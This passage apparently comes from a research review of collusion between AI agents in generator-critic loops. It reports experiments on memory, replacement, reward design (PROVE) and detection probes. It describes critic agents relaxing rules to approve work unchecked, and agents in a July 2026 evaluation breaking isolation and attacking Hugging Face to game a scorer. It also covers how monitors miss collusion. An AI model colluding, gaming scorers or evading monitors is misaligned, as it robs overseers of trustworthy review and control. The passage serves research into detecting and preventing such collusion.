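Pairs that had never received a reward did not collude in any of 450 episodes. The reward was therefore needed to start the collusion but not to maintain it. Only the audit message clearly reduced collusion, and its effect was large in just one model.

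These rates may be too high for agents in general, because Cahyono selected pairs that had already colluded. The task also matters. In a small pilot in which GPT-6-Luna searched databases, collusion continued when the reward stopped silently, but with the notice, only one episode in 25 was collusive.

### Removing the agents' memory

Shi, Zhang and Yang found that limiting the interaction history reduced collusion, according to Luo and colleagues. Cahyono later tested which parts of that history mattered. In each test, the reward stopped without notice and both agents lost the same part of their memory of earlier episodes.

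| What both agents lost | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Private reflections | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Reasons given for past verdicts | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| Past messages to each other | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Wiping memory completely ended collusion in every history, but removing one part often did not, so a designer who trims or summarizes a critic's memory cannot assume that the collusion has stopped.

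In a pilot with five GPT-6-Luna histories, Cahyono varied how many past episodes the agents could remember. With a memory of two episodes, collusion stopped at once. With five, it continued in 24% of the next five episodes and in none of the five after that. With the full history, the collusion rate stayed at 72% throughout. Collusion faded as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory, even though the agents could still remember episodes of unrewarded collusion.

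The effect of a memory wipe lasts only while the agents have no incentive to relearn the habit. When Cahyono wiped both agents' memories but kept the reward, they both accepted in 12% of the next five episodes with GPT-6-Luna, 16% with Gemini and 79% with DeepSeek.

This is good evidence for starting each review in a new session, but not for hiding the generator's account of the work under review, which is what designers usually hide. The agents lost only their memory of earlier reviews, including how their own verdicts had turned out. The collusion began because the critic could not see the log of the work it was reviewing.

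Cahyono also removed this cause by lifting the message limit and giving the critic complete logs of faulty work. Agents that had been colluding and still had their memory accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces, and agents with no memory accepted none. Every piece in this test was faulty, so the test does not show how the agents would have treated good work.

Lifting the limit may not be enough if the generator has to send the log itself. When Luo and colleagues ran the game without a tight limit, the complete log failed to arrive in 37% of cases, even when they ignored differences in formatting. The untrained agents accepted the work in almost all of those cases. A safer design would have software deliver the log and block approval until it arrives.

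### Replacing one agent

Replacing a colluding agent helped only partly. Cahyono made one agent a newcomer by wiping its memory, while its partner kept its own. With the reward stopped, the newcomers never accepted in 294 verdicts. But their partners kept accepting without the log, in 73% of verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini.

While the reward remained in place, the newcomers also learned to accept. Collusion resumed within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, whereas it began that quickly in only 2 of 15 runs when both agents were new. For Gemini, it resumed in 13 of 15 runs and began in 4 of 15 with two new agents. DeepSeek pairs always resumed colluding.

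Collusion resumed in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer came from another developer. In every combination of models, it resumed more often than it arose between two new agents. A critic from another model family therefore offers little protection if it remembers past reviews and receives the same feedback.

### Learned habit or deliberate coordination

Mutual approval can arise in this game without an exchange of favors. A correct verdict earns points for both agents, whatever the other agent decides, so each can learn separately that accepting earns points.

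The agents' private reflections suggest that this is what usually happens. Luo and colleagues found that 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents and all 100 Claude Opus 4.6 agents wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first accepted without the log. Opus agents that were still rejecting accepted in the next episode 97% of the time after writing such a note, and never after writing other notes. The notes seem to matter mainly at the start, since deleting them later had little effect in Cahyono's experiment.

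In Cahyono's histories, collusion began with an open agreement in 5 of 15 Gemini pairs, 4 of 15 DeepSeek pairs and no GPT-6-Luna pairs. GPT-6-Luna and Gemini agents also accepted work less often once they had a partner who rejected theirs, which is some sign of reciprocity.

Cahyono then tested whether colluding GPT-6-Luna agents would also lie or approve wrong work for their partners. An auditor asked each agent whether the complete log had arrived, and the partner would lose 10 points if the agent honestly answered "no". All 60 answers were honest. When a partner admitted that its work might be wrong and asked for approval anyway, the agents accepted wrong work in only 2 of 27 cases. Their collusion consisted of relaxing one rule that they could not satisfy, and they did not hide it.

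Agents coordinated more actively in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. They should have been isolated from one another, but they created a shared message board and took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. According to an investigation that Luo and colleagues cite, they were trying to get credit from the automatic scorer for impossible tasks. No human had directed them to do so.

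Clearing memory may also work less well against agents that pursue goals of their own. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026), removing memory cut the spread of misaligned goals from 71% to 11%, but some goals still spread through files.

### Training agents to follow the rule

Luo and colleagues tried to remove the habit by training, without taking away the agents' memory or changing the feedback. An obvious approach is to reward correct verdicts and add a penalty for accepting wrong work. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and accepting wrong work costs a further λ. If the other agent's work is right with probability p, accepting without evidence still pays whenever

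```
λ < (4p − 2) / (1 − p)
```

The penalty would have to exceed about 11 points when 87% of the work is right, 36 when 95% is right and 196 when 99% is right, so a fixed penalty would stop working as generators improved.

PROVE instead makes the reward depend on whether the evidence arrived:

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log received, work right | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log received, work wrong | −1 | +1 |
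| Complete log not received | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting is now always better, however reliable the other agent is. With the log, a correct verdict earns more than refusing to check, so the agent has no reason to reject everything. A program checks whether the log arrived by comparing the messages with the original, so no model has to judge this. Luo and colleagues also rewarded each agent for solving its own task. Leaving out that reward lowered task success from 86.7% to 80.8% in a comparison after four rounds of training.

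They trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 interactions of six episodes each, then tested it for ten episodes on task sequences it had not seen.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which both agents accepted without the log | 65.0% | 1.0% |
| Verdicts that accepted without the log | 72.5% | 5.5% |
| Tasks solved, with and without the message limit | 87.0% | 86.5% |
| Work accepted when the complete log had arrived | 92.0% | 92.3% |

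The 1% is a single episode out of 100. Because the trained agents kept rejecting work, they found out 164 times that they had rejected good work, compared with 50 times for the untrained agents. They still wrote notes relaxing the rule after 32% of these discoveries, down from 78%, but seldom acted on the notes. When a trained agent played with an untrained one, it accepted work without the log in only 8.5% of its verdicts.

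The behavior carried over to a reworded rule and to different message limits, but Luo and colleagues trained and tested it only within this game. The method also needs a rule that software can check, such as "approve only after the tests pass", so it would not apply directly to a rule that requires judgment, such as "approve only if the argument is convincing".

### Audits and detection

*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) audited 19 models in teams that had to divide work, such as software tasks. Two of the agents had a private channel, and the audit measured whether the pair gained relative to the rest of the team. A model also scored their private messages from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion.

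| Instructions to the pair | Models whose pairs gained an advantage | Models whose message score rose by at least 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task instructions | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Maximize the pair's own reward | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The first row is weak evidence of spontaneous collusion. If the channel had no effect, about half of the models would still show a small advantage by chance. Nakamura and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of an extra way to communicate. In one of their examples of unprompted messages, an agent proposes that the two avoid duplicating work, which is ordinary teamwork.

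The audit is more useful as a warning about methods. Some pairs discussed plans to collude in their messages but did not carry them out, while others gained an advantage without sending suspicious messages. A monitor that reads only the conversation can therefore produce both false positives and false negatives.

Other researchers look for collusion in the models' internal activity. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) trained probes on committees of four agents, two of which had secret instructions to steer a vote, and then tested the probes on other tasks. When agents passed hidden signals during a card game, the best method for each model had an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. On more varied tasks, which included sabotaged code review, the best method for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model caught only 38% of the collusion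 at a false alarm rate of 1%.

The probes did worse when nobody had told the agents to collude. Rose and colleagues repeated the review game with a Qwen3 model, and at least one agent accepted without the required evidence in 229 of 480 episodes. The best of five detection methods had an AUROC of 0.73, and three did no better than guessing.

A model that read the agents' stated reasons and reflections found collusive reasoning in only 2 of the 229 episodes. This may not contradict the notes that Luo and colleagues found, because relaxing a rule is different from announcing a plan to collude, and the experiments used different models. Rose and colleagues say they cannot yet tell whether their agents colluded deliberately or just judged badly.

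*Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) presents a method for detecting collusion without labeled examples, by searching for concepts that are active in two agents but not in the others. On the committee tasks, its average AUROC was 0.92, close to the 0.99 of trained probes. On tasks where agents had different roles, such as one developer and three reviewers, its average AUROC fell to 0.52, little better than guessing.

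The method is poorly suited to an ordinary generator and critic loop. It assumes that all the agents run on the same model and that the honest ones share a role. It also compares each pair of agents with the agents outside that pair, and a loop with one generator and one critic has no other agents.

Software can check for the kind of collusion in the review game more simply, by recording whether the critic received the required evidence before it approved the work, as the program in PROVE does. This doesn't require interpreting the agents' motives.

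### How closely the game resembles an ordinary loop

In most of the loops described earlier, the critic gains nothing by approving. The generator does not review the critic's work in return, and nobody tells the critic whether its verdict was right. If the critic starts each round in a new session, it also cannot remember earlier verdicts. The experiments give little reason to expect collusion under these conditions, since agents without a reward never colluded and those in their first episode followed the rule.

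Cahyono's replacement test without the reward comes closest to a system like Rethlas, where the generator keeps its history but each draft goes to a new critic. The newcomers followed the rule even though their partners were used to having summaries accepted. But the test lasted only five episodes, and the partners had not been trained to persuade a critic.

The risk is greater for a reviewer that works with the same team for months and remembers how people responded. Suppose it refuses to approve code changes without test results, and programmers keep replying that the change was fine. If most changes are fine, these replies are accurate, and they could teach the reviewer to stop asking for the results. None of these experiments tested such a reviewer, but the feedback would have the same structure as in the game.

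A new session would not help if the critic had learned the same lesson in training. Training a critic only on whether its verdicts turn out to be right, and not on whether it had the evidence, gives it the same incentive to approve without checking.
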